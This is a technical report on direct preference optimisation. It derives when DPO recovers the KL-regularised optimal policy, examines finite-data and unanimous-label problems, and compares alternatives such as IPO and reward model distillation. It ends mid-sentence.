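# Does direct preference optimisation recover the reward-maximising policy? The guarantee and its limits with finite data

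## Preference data and the two ways to train on it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model to give the kind of response people prefer. It uses a set of comparisons, in each of which a person has seen two responses to a prompt and picked the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to pursue a goal that developers already pursued through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a second network to predict people's choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that this network scores highly. DPO does not need the second network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

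Both training methods assume that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that people usually pick the response with the higher reward. Their choices therefore carry information about the reward, and the reward determines the best way of answering prompts. The questions are whether DPO finds that way of answering and how much data it needs. With unlimited data and some further assumptions, DPO does find it. Most of the difficulty arises because real datasets are finite.

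### What a preference dataset contains

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, the response that the annotator preferred, and the response that the annotator rejected. For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", the preferred response might explain how air scatters sunlight, and the rejected one might claim that the sky reflects the sea. The record does not include a rating of either response's quality. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, and the preferred one merely less so. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may favour a response because it is long, or favour a false one because it sounds confident.

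Two early datasets show how such records are collected. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at every turn. The workers picked the more helpful response or, in a separate collection, the more harmful one. They made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and could also mark how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

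For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, since they share responses and come from one person's judgement. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate examples, their model overfit after a single pass over the data, meaning that it learned quirks of its training examples and did worse on new ones. Counting pairs can therefore lead us to overestimate how much information a dataset contains.

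Most preference pairs have one label. To imitate ordinary data collection, *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly kept one of the four labels that MultiPref has for each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per pair and had to discard most of one dataset. MultiPref is unusual in having several labels per pair, as is HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that datasets that keep every annotator's label are scarce. Extra labels may also be lost before training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), for example, averaged the three most similar annotations for each pair and rounded the result to one overall preference.

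People often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers. A single label records the result of one comparison, so it doesn't show whether the winning response would be preferred nine times in ten or barely more than half the time.

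### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices back to rewards, one needs a rule that connects the two. Both RLHF and DPO normally use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sports results. Write r∗(x, y) for the true reward of response y to prompt x. The model then gives the chance that response y₁ beats response y₂ as

σ(r∗(x, y₁) − r∗(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance each. If the first response has a reward 1 higher than the second, it wins 73% of the time; a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

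The model therefore allows for labels that favour the worse response. When the two rewards differ by 1, more than a quarter of labels do so, and two people who judge the pair independently agree only about 61% of the time. The levels of disagreement that Ouyang and Bai report are compatible with a single hidden reward, but they do not prove that one exists.

The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes none of the predicted choices. Comparisons can therefore show how far apart two responses are, but not how good they are in absolute terms. This is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward also leaves the best way of answering that prompt unchanged.

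### RLHF step by step

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each token it might write next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y to each prompt x, called the policy and written π(y | x).

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses that people have written. Later training starts from the resulting model. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy π_ref, to measure how far that training has moved the model.

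Next comes the reward model. Developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). They then train it on the preference pairs with the loss

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the annotator's label. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. It is 0.69 for a tie and 1.31 if the preferred response scores 1 lower. Minimising the average loss means choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. Because the loss determines only differences in reward, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their finished reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

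Bai and colleagues tested whether the scores predict real choices, using comparisons held back from training. They measured how often the higher-scoring response had won at small and large score differences. With a reward model trained on the helpfulness data alone, the results followed the logistic curve closely; with the mixture of helpful and harmless data, the model was slightly under-confident. This is good evidence that score differences predict win rates correctly on average. It is weaker evidence for the Bradley-Terry model itself, because an average over many pairs can lie on the curve while individual pairs lie far from it.

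The last step changes the policy. The aim is a high score from the reward model without straying too far from the reference policy, and developers write this as one quantity to maximise:

(average reward of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is the regularised objective. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and infinite if π gives positive probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence, so π stays close to π_ref when β is large and can move further away to gain reward when β is small.

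The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The scores roughly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent progress came from exploiting errors specific to that model.

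Most early RLHF systems maximised the objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. It works in rounds:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty, β log(π/π_ref).
3. A further network, the value function, predicts the score to expect. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than predicted, and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one.
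4. After a few such updates, the policy writes new responses and the cycle repeats.

The updates in step 3 reuse responses from a slightly older version of the policy. To guard against overshooting, PPO ignores any further push on a token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one has passed a set limit in the desired direction. The reward model judges all of these responses without human review. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels at this stage.

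### DPO in outline

DPO trains on the same pairs but needs neither a reward model nor newly generated responses. For each pair, the trainer computes the probability of both responses under the policy and under the frozen reference policy. It then minimises a single supervised loss with the same logistic form as the reward model's. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the same ratio under the reference policy. The strength β appears in this loss too, and the next section explains why minimising it should lead to the policy that RLHF is meant to find. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that produced the dataset's responses as the reference. Where no such model was available, they made a substitute by fine-tuning a language model on the preferred responses.

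### Which policy counts as the right one

The phrase "reward-maximising policy" has two readings, and they can lead to quite different behaviour. Take a prompt with just two possible responses, A with a true reward of 1 and B with a true reward of 0, and a reference policy that gives each of them half the time. A policy that maximises reward alone always answers A. For the regularised objective, let p be the probability of A. The quantity to maximise is

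p − β[p log 2p + (1 − p) log 2(1 − p)],

and setting its derivative to zero gives p = σ(1/β). With β = 1, the best policy answers A 73% of the time. With β = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and with β = 0.1 it is above 99.9%. (At β = 1 it equals A's chance of beating B in a comparison, but only because the reference policy happened to treat the two alike.)

Always answering A earns a higher average reward than the 73% policy (1 versus 0.73) but scores lower on the regularised objective with β = 1 (0.31 versus 0.62). The best regularised policy also depends heavily on the reference policy. If the reference policy had given A only 1% of the time, the best regularised policy at β = 1 would still give it less than 3% of the time, even though A is the better response.

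DPO aims at the policy that maximises the regularised objective for the true reward, which this report calls the regularised optimum, π∗. A proof that DPO comes close to π∗ therefore does not prove that it earns nearly the highest possible reward. As β shrinks towards zero, π∗ approaches plain reward maximisation, but only among responses that the reference policy can give. Plain maximisation is not obviously the better goal. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that without the penalty all probability goes to the single highest-scoring response and minority preferences are ignored.

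### Two meanings of "slow"

In papers on DPO, "slow" and "fast" may refer either to how many comparisons the method needs before its answer is accurate or to how many training steps it needs to reach the answer that a given set of comparisons supports.

More training steps cannot make up for too few comparisons. Suppose 100 people compare two responses whose rewards differ by 1. The share who pick the better response will typically miss the true 73% by about 4 percentage points, and going over the same 100 labels again doesn't reduce that error. Halving it takes 400 people. A dataset may also be large enough to determine the right policy while the training procedure approaches that policy slowly.

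Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO "converges to its best performance relatively quickly", measured in training steps. They trained on a fixed set of dialogues and tracked how often GPT-4, an OpenAI model serving as judge, preferred the policy's responses to the ones annotators had chosen. The result does not show how many dialogues the method needed.

Some experiments mix the effect of more data with the effect of more training steps. Bai and colleagues found that the accuracy of their reward models rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of comparisons doubled. But they made only one pass over the data, which is common with reward models because further passes tend to overfit. In a single pass every step uses new comparisons, so the accuracy curve alone doesn't show whether the gain came from the extra data or the extra steps. To separate them, an experimenter has to hold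 one fixed and vary the other.

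## The derivation of DPO and what it guarantees with unlimited data

For any reward, a short formula gives the policy that maximises the regularised objective, and the formula can be rearranged to recover the reward from that policy. RLHF goes from a reward to a policy, but DPO uses the rearranged formula to treat the policy as an indirect description of a reward, and adjusts the policy until that reward fits people's choices.

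### From a reward to its best policy

Take one prompt x and any reward r. For that prompt, the regularised objective is

Σ_y π(y | x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))],

where the sum runs over every possible response. Suppose for now that π can be any probability distribution at all, so that each prompt is a separate problem. Rafailov and colleagues solve it by comparing π with one particular distribution. Start from the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

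π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

If we put this expression for r into the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π and π_r are identical and positive otherwise, so π_r is the only maximiser. For the true reward r∗, this maximiser is the regularised optimum π∗. By the same equation, the regularised value of any other policy π is lower than that of π∗ by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π∗), which is the regularised suboptimality gap of π.

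The formula is older than DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 responses that are 20 tokens long. RLHF avoids the sum by using reinforcement learning to move towards π_r step by step.

### From the policy back to the reward

The rearranged formula holds for every reward, including the true one:

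r∗(x, y) = β log(π∗(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

So far the argument has assumed nothing about how people choose between responses. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) makes use of this, combining the same formula with preference models that allow ties. The Bradley-Terry model enters only at the next step. It makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards, and since both responses answer the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other removes it:

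P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log(π∗(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π∗(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))).

No reward appears on the right-hand side, and no sum over all responses. DPO puts the trainable policy π in place of the unknown π∗ and looks for the π that makes the annotators' labels most probable. The loss for one record is therefore

−log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))),

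where each probability is conditional on the prompt. This is the reward model's loss from the previous section with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. That quantity is the policy's implicit reward, and the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses is their margin.

Each training step on a pair pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The size of the push is proportional to the probability of the opposite label under the current implicit rewards, so pairs that these rewards rank in the wrong order get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

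The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two responses. In the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, a person picks a response as the best with probability proportional to exp(reward), then picks the best of those that remain in the same way, and so on. The probability of each choice depends only on reward differences, so Z(x) cancels.

### Rewards that differ by a function of the prompt

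Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards r and r′ equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). As the previous section noted, such rewards predict the same choices and have the same best policy. The policy stays the same because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every term π_ref exp(r/β) in the closed form by exp(f(x)/β). Z(x) is multiplied by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

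DPO's implicit rewards all have the form β log(π/π_ref), where the probabilities in π must sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of this form, so DPO can represent every class. Subtracting β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, from any reward r in the class gives β log(π_r/π_ref), which has the required form. To prove uniqueness, suppose that policies π and π′ have implicit rewards in the same class, so that the rewards differ by some f(x). Then π′(y | x) = π(y | x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sides sum to 1 over the responses, so exp(f(x)/β) = 1 and f(x) = 0.

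Since each prompt has its own β log Z(x), implicit rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. If a response to one prompt has an implicit reward of 2 and a response to another prompt has an implicit reward of 1, the first response is not necessarily better.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a poor one, a fair one and a good one, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy's probabilities rank them in the wrong order. The table gives π∗ for three values of β.

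| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r∗ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference policy π_ref | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| π∗ with β = 3 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| π∗ with β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| π∗ with β = 0.1 | 0.000000005 | 0.00007 | 0.99993 |

For β = 1, the three products π_ref exp(r∗/β) are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, Z = 2.79, gives the policy's probabilities, about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. This policy scores 1.03 on the regularised objective. Keeping the reference policy would score 0.70, and always giving the good response would score only 0.39, because the penalty for moving that far from the reference policy outweighs the extra reward.

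Now suppose that we know only the two policies and want the rewards. The ratios π∗/π_ref are 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65, and their logarithms, −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, are the implicit rewards. Each is lower than the true reward (0, 1 or 2) by log Z = 1.03, but the differences between them are exactly right. A response gains probability only if its true reward exceeds β log Z(x), which makes its implicit reward positive. The fair response has a slightly negative implicit reward, so its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.29, even though it is better than the response that the reference policy gives most often.

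With β = 0.1, nearly all the probability goes to the good response, and π∗ is almost the same as the policy that maximises reward alone. The reward differences can still be recovered, because β times the logarithms of the ratios gives −1.84, −0.84 and 0.16, but the calculation now depends on probabilities as small as five in a billion. With β = 3, the penalty is so strong that π∗ keeps the reference policy's order, and the poor response remains the most likely of the three.

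### The guarantee and its conditions

The derivation shows that π∗ predicts people's choices correctly, but not yet that DPO training finds π∗, since some other policy might predict them equally well. To determine whether one does, we need to define "unlimited data" precisely.

Suppose that n people independently compare the same two responses, and that each chooses the first with probability p. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes the number who choose it as a binomial count, which averages np. As n grows, the share of labels for the first response settles at p and the share for the second at 1 − p. If the policy's implicit rewards predict that the first response wins with probability q, the average loss on this pair approaches

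−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

This expression is the cross-entropy between the true and predicted probabilities. Averaging it over prompts and pairs gives the population loss, which includes both possible labels for every pair. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write the loss the same way in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, with pairs drawn from the reference policy.

Assume that each prompt has a finite number of possible responses, as it does if there is a limit on length. The guarantee then needs five conditions:

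1. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for a fixed true reward r∗.
2. The reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and β is greater than zero.
3. The compared pairs link all the responses to a prompt. Any two responses either appear together in a comparison or lie at the ends of a chain of comparisons.
4. The policy class, meaning the set of policies that training can produce, contains π∗.
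5. Training finds an exact minimiser of the population loss.

Under these conditions DPO returns π∗ for every prompt in the data distribution.

The proof begins with a single pair of responses, where p is the probability that a label favours the better response and q is the model's estimate of p. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is smallest only when q = p. The smallest loss is above zero because some labels favour the worse response. For two responses whose rewards differ by 1, p is 0.73 and the smallest loss is 0.58.

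The population loss is lowest when a policy reaches this minimum on every pair. The derivation shows that π∗ does so, and the policy class contains π∗. Every exact minimiser must therefore also match the true probability on every pair that people compare. Since σ is strictly increasing, matching these probabilities means that a minimiser's implicit reward differences equal the true reward differences on those pairs.

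Because the comparisons link all the responses, this also holds for pairs that were never compared directly. In the example, suppose people compare the poor response with the fair one and the fair one with the good one, but never the poor one with the good one. The first two reward differences are both 1, so the third must be 2. For each prompt, the implicit reward therefore equals r∗(x, y) plus a constant. The policy's probabilities sum to 1 only if that constant is −β log Z(x), which makes the policy π∗.

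### How demanding the conditions are

Language models meet the second condition in a formal sense, because they give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. The other four are harder to meet. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) makes similar assumptions in order to analyse DPO. It assumes that the policy class contains the solution, the data identify the parameters, comparisons provide enough coverage, and the population loss has a single minimiser. It also explains how coverage can fail even when data are plentiful. If all the candidate responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, comparing them gives little information about how the policy should change.

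The fourth condition always holds for a tabular policy, which can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. A neural network has far fewer parameters than this would require, and a later section covers policy classes that do not contain π∗.

The fifth condition is less of an obstacle for tabular policies. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that if every response has a positive chance of appearing in a comparison, the population loss is a strictly convex function of the implicit rewards, except in the direction in which they all rise or fall by the same amount. Training therefore cannot settle at a local minimum that is not also a global minimum. The result does not extend to neural networks, because the loss need not be convex in their weights.

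The guarantee holds for any source of compared responses, provided the comparisons link all the responses. Chen and colleagues prove that, under Bradley-Terry preferences, DPO's solution is the same for every sampling distribution that covers all responses. They also prove that for any other kind of preferences, the solution varies with the sampling distribution.

Shi and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO both achieve the highest attainable regularised value if the class of reward models contains r∗, the policy class contains π∗, and optimisation is exact with infinite data. The two methods may approach that value differently and need different amounts of data to get close to it.

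### What this implies for finite data

An estimator is consistent if the probability of an error larger than any fixed size falls to zero as data accumulate. Rafailov and colleagues claim that DPO is consistent under suitable assumptions about the data, because it is a Bradley-Terry model written in different variables.

The reasoning takes two steps. First, clearly wrong rewards must have a clearly higher population loss than the true rewards. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) proves this for Bradley-Terry parameters. For every distance ε > 0 there is a positive number c(ε) such that, if parameters are at least ε from the truth, the average KL divergence of their choice probabilities from the true ones is at least c(ε). This divergence is the amount by which their cross-entropy exceeds the minimum. The guaranteed gap c(ε) shrinks in proportion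 to the probability of the rarest pair.

Second, the empirical loss, the average over the finite dataset, approaches the population loss as the number of labels for each linking pair grows. Eventually the two losses differ by less than half c(ε), both at the true rewards and at all rewards exactly ε away from them. The true rewards then have a lower empirical loss than any rewards at that distance. Because the empirical loss is convex, its minimiser lies less than ε from the true rewards.

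This argument doesn't establish how many labels "eventually" requires. The number depends on c(ε), which depends on the unknown rewards. Suppose an estimate of the reward difference between two responses is wrong by 0.1. If the true difference is 1, the error raises the population loss by about 0.001. If the true difference is 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the same error raises the loss by only about 0.0000002, so detecting it takes far more labels. No fixed number of labels is enough for all possible rewards, so the infinite-data guarantee gives no rate of convergence.

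A smaller β also makes the policy more sensitive to errors in reward differences, because these are divided by β. With β = 1, an error of 0.1 changes the ratio between two responses' probabilities by about 10%. With β = 0.1, it changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7. Such errors vanish in the limit of unlimited data, but real preference datasets are far from that limit, and most have only one label per pair.

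### Must the optimum favour the preferred response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the guarantee needs a further condition. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if, for every pair in the data, π∗ gives the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. The closed form shows when this happens:

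log(π∗(preferred)/π∗(dispreferred)) = log(π_ref(preferred)/π_ref(dispreferred)) + Δ/β,

where Δ is the amount by which the preferred response's true reward exceeds the other's. The left-hand side is negative if the reference policy favours the dispreferred response strongly enough to outweigh Δ/β. In the example with three responses, the condition holds for every pair when β = 1 and fails for every pair when β = 3.

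The proof of the guarantee above does not use this condition. It works for β = 3 as well as for β = 1, so the two theorems cannot both be right.

The disagreement comes from a step in the appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper. They take a pair that violates the condition and alter π∗ slightly, making the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, so that the logarithm of the ratio between them rises by 2ε. They then calculate the change in DPO's loss on that pair, which, apart from a factor for how often the pair occurs, is

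log σ(Δ) − log σ(Δ + 2βε).

This is negative, so they conclude that the altered policy has a lower loss and that π∗ does not minimise DPO's loss. But the formula covers only the labels that favour the preferred response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, some labels favour the dispreferred response, and the altered policy makes those labels less probable.

The rewards of the poor and fair responses differ by 1. If ε raises the margin between them from 1 to 2, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.13 when the fair response wins, but rises from 1.31 to 2.13 when the poor response wins. The fair response wins 73% of the time, so the altered policy's average loss is 0.66, up from 0.58, as the guarantee implies.

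The calculation also doesn't depend on the condition being violated. The expression is negative for any Δ and any reference policy, so the same steps would show that π∗ fails to minimise DPO's loss even when the condition holds. That would contradict the other half of Yang and colleagues' theorem, where they treat π∗ as the maximum-likelihood solution. This is correct only if either response in a pair can be labelled as preferred.

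This stems from an ambiguity in the word "preferred", which can mean the response with the higher true reward or the response that won a particular comparison. With Bradley-Terry labels these are often different responses. In a clarification, Yang and colleagues accept that substituting π∗ into the Bradley-Terry formula is valid whichever response π∗ favours. They maintain, however, that DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred response gains probability, so that its optimum lies at an infinite margin. This is true when the same response wins every comparison of a pair, as it must when each pair has only one label. But then the margin has no finite optimum even if the reference policy ranks every pair correctly. Whichever response the reference policy favours, DPO's minimiser is π∗ with labels in both directions and is not π∗ with labels in only one, so the proposed condition makes no difference.

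*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) gives another explanation of why labels in both directions keep the margin finite. It splits the population loss into two parts that together have the same gradient as the original. The first part rewards the policy for raising the probability of responses that win more than half of their comparisons. The second penalises any margin that moves the predicted probability away from one half. For a single pair with margin m, and leaving out a common factor, the first part is a gain of (p − ½)m, while the penalty grows at a rate that approaches ½ per unit of m. If p is below 1, the penalty eventually grows faster than the gain, so the margin stops at a finite value.

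*FestDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to generators that produce their output in a few steps, also derives that DPO and the regularised objective have the same optimum under Bradley-Terry preferences, without the condition Yang and colleagues propose.

### When the optimum itself favours the worse response

Part of Yang and colleagues' argument still holds. The regularised optimum can favour a response that people usually reject, and DPO can reach a low loss with a policy that does the same. With β = 3 in the example, the good response beats the poor one in 88% of comparisons, yet π∗ gives the poor response more often. In another appendix, Yang and colleagues recognise that RLHF leads to the same ranking here and describe it as the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. They nevertheless class such policies as an "undesirable solution space" for DPO. Whenever the reference policy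 outweighs the reward, that space contains π∗, the policy that RLHF also targets. A developer who dislikes the result can lower β, start from a better reference policy or choose a different objective. Switching from DPO to RLHF with the same β and reference policy would not change the target.

Yang and colleagues also estimated that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, π∗ would favour the dispreferred response in 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset. This figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. In their calculation Δ/β averaged 0.20, while the reference policy's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the reference policy determined the order of almost every pair. With β = 0.1, the average reward difference was 0.02, and under the Bradley-Terry model a response with that advantage would win only 50.5% of comparisons. If annotators' real preferences were clearer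 than that, the rewards in the calculation were too small and the estimate is too high. Length also affects the log-ratios, since a long response usually has a much lower probability than a short one, whatever its quality.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO). They add to the regularised objective a term, with strength γ, that rewards the policy for giving preferred responses a higher probability than dispreferred ones. After an approximation, this leads to DPO's loss with an extra amount subtracted from the margin:

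γ(1/π_ref(preferred) + 1/π_ref(dispreferred)).

The policy must then separate the two responses by more than DPO would require, and setting γ to zero recovers DPO. CPO is therefore designed to find a different policy from π∗, so its success or failure is not evidence of whether DPO finds π∗.

It may still be a useful aim. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CPO and with DPO, then tested both models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user queries. CPO had a win rate of 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark, the win rates were much closer, at 25.2% for CPO and 24.6% for DPO.

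The difference was larger when they deliberately spoiled the reference policy by first training it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then applied each method to the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, against 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. We should expect a poor reference policy to do DPO some harm, because the closed form defines π∗ as the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted, so a worse reference gives a worse π∗ at the same β. The experiment did not include a policy trained with RLHF from the same spoiled reference, so we cannot tell whether DPO did worse than RLHF would have done.

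## What few labels and uncompared responses do to the solution

Suppose that n people compare the same two responses to a prompt, and the better response wins each comparison with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference between the true rewards. If it wins k times, the empirical loss on the pair is smallest when the policy's margin equals log(k/(n − k)). DPO's estimate of Δ is therefore the observed win rate converted back into a reward difference. This estimate is noisy when there are few labels, and infinite when they all agree. DPO has no estimate for a response that nobody compared.

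### One pair of responses

The observed win rate typically misses p by √(p(1 − p)/n). A small error in the win rate becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the reward difference, so the estimate of Δ has a variance of about

1/(n p(1 − p)).

When Δ = 1, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.23, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 510 labels. When Δ = 3, reaching 0.1 takes about 2,200 labels, because the worse response wins only one comparison in 21 and the estimate depends on counting those rare wins. The last two columns of the table show how often all the labels on a pair agree.

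| True difference Δ | Better response wins | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 | 5 labels all agree | 20 labels all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 | 6% | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 73% | 510 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 950 | 53% | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | 2,200 | 78% | 38% |

With β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the reward difference changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of 2.7. How much this matters depends on π∗. If π∗ gives each response half the time, the error shifts the split to 73:27. If Δ = 1 and the reference policy is evenly split, π∗ gives the better response 99.995% of the time, and the same error leaves that share above 99.98%.

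The regularised value of π is lower than that of π∗ by β · KL(π ‖ π∗). For a small error e in the reward difference, this gap is about q(1 − q)e²/(2β), where q is the probability π∗ gives to one of the two responses. For the even split, the gap is about 0.01.

The same errors arise in RLHF. A reward model that can score every response independently, when fitted to the same labels, gives the two responses the same difference in score, log(k/(n − k)). The policy that maximises the regularised objective for those scores is the one DPO finds, with the same error.

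### When all the labels agree

If the same response wins every comparison, the loss on the pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. This loss falls from 0.69 at m = 0 to 0.05 at m = 3 and 0.00005 at m = 10, but never reaches zero. The empirical loss therefore has no finite minimiser, and lowering it further always means making the rejected response less probable. With five labels and Δ = 1, the same response wins every comparison 21% of the time, and with the usual single label this is always the case.

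The problem also arises with more than two responses, whenever one group has beaten the rest at least once and never lost to them. Raising the implicit rewards of the whole group by the same amount then always lowers the loss.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) describe this as overfitting that makes the KL penalty ineffective. In their example, one response wins 80% of comparisons, so it has a 51% chance of winning all three if we collect three labels. If it does, DPO's optimal policy never gives the other response, whatever the value of β. They also trained small policies on three responses with one label per pair, where one response beat both of the others. DPO converged to always giving that response at every β they tried.

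In theory, RLHF has the same problem, because the rewards that best fit unanimous labels are infinite too. Azar and colleagues argue that it does better in practice because developers regularise their reward models, which keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. This argument is about how people train the models rather than about the two objectives. They acknowledge that developers can also limit overfitting in DPO by stopping training early.

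### Changing the loss or restoring the reward model

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the reward in the regularised objective with the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the policy that produced the data. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, no response can gain enough to cancel the penalty's effect. Suppose one of two responses always wins, and the reference policy and the data source both produce each response half the time. IPO's optimum produces the winner with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% for β = 1 and 99.3% for β = 0.1, whereas DPO's optimum always produces the winner.

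For a labelled pair, the IPO loss is proportional to

(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h is the margin divided by β. The loss is smallest at a margin of ½, and a larger margin raises it again. If the labels on a single pair conflict, some of them pull the margin towards ½ and the others towards −½, so it settles at k/n − ½.

However, IPO does not recover π∗, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds and labels are unlimited. For two responses whose true rewards differ by 1, the margin settles at 0.23. With one label per pair, every pair has the same target, regardless of how clear the preference is. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this amplifies the training signal on pairs whose true reward difference is below ½ and weakens it on clearer pairs.

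*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) identifies another side effect. Under IPO, further evidence that one response is better than another can bring their implicit rewards closer together. Suppose response A has beaten B and B has beaten C. IPO can fit both margins at exactly ½, which puts A's implicit reward 1 above C's. If we add a label in which A beats C, the loss pulls that margin towards ½ as well, and the gap between A and C shrinks to ⅔.

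Fisch and colleagues also prove that a flexible policy can minimise DPO's loss while giving nearly all its probability to responses that are not in the dataset. They assume that each response appears in only one pair, that each pair has one label, and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. Driving the probabilities of all rejected responses to zero then minimises the loss, as long as each preferred response keeps some probability, however small. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a solution, but doesn't remove it.

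They prefer to bring back the reward model without bringing back reinforcement learning. In their method, reward model distillation, developers train a reward model r̂ and then fit the policy's margins to its score differences. The loss for a pair is

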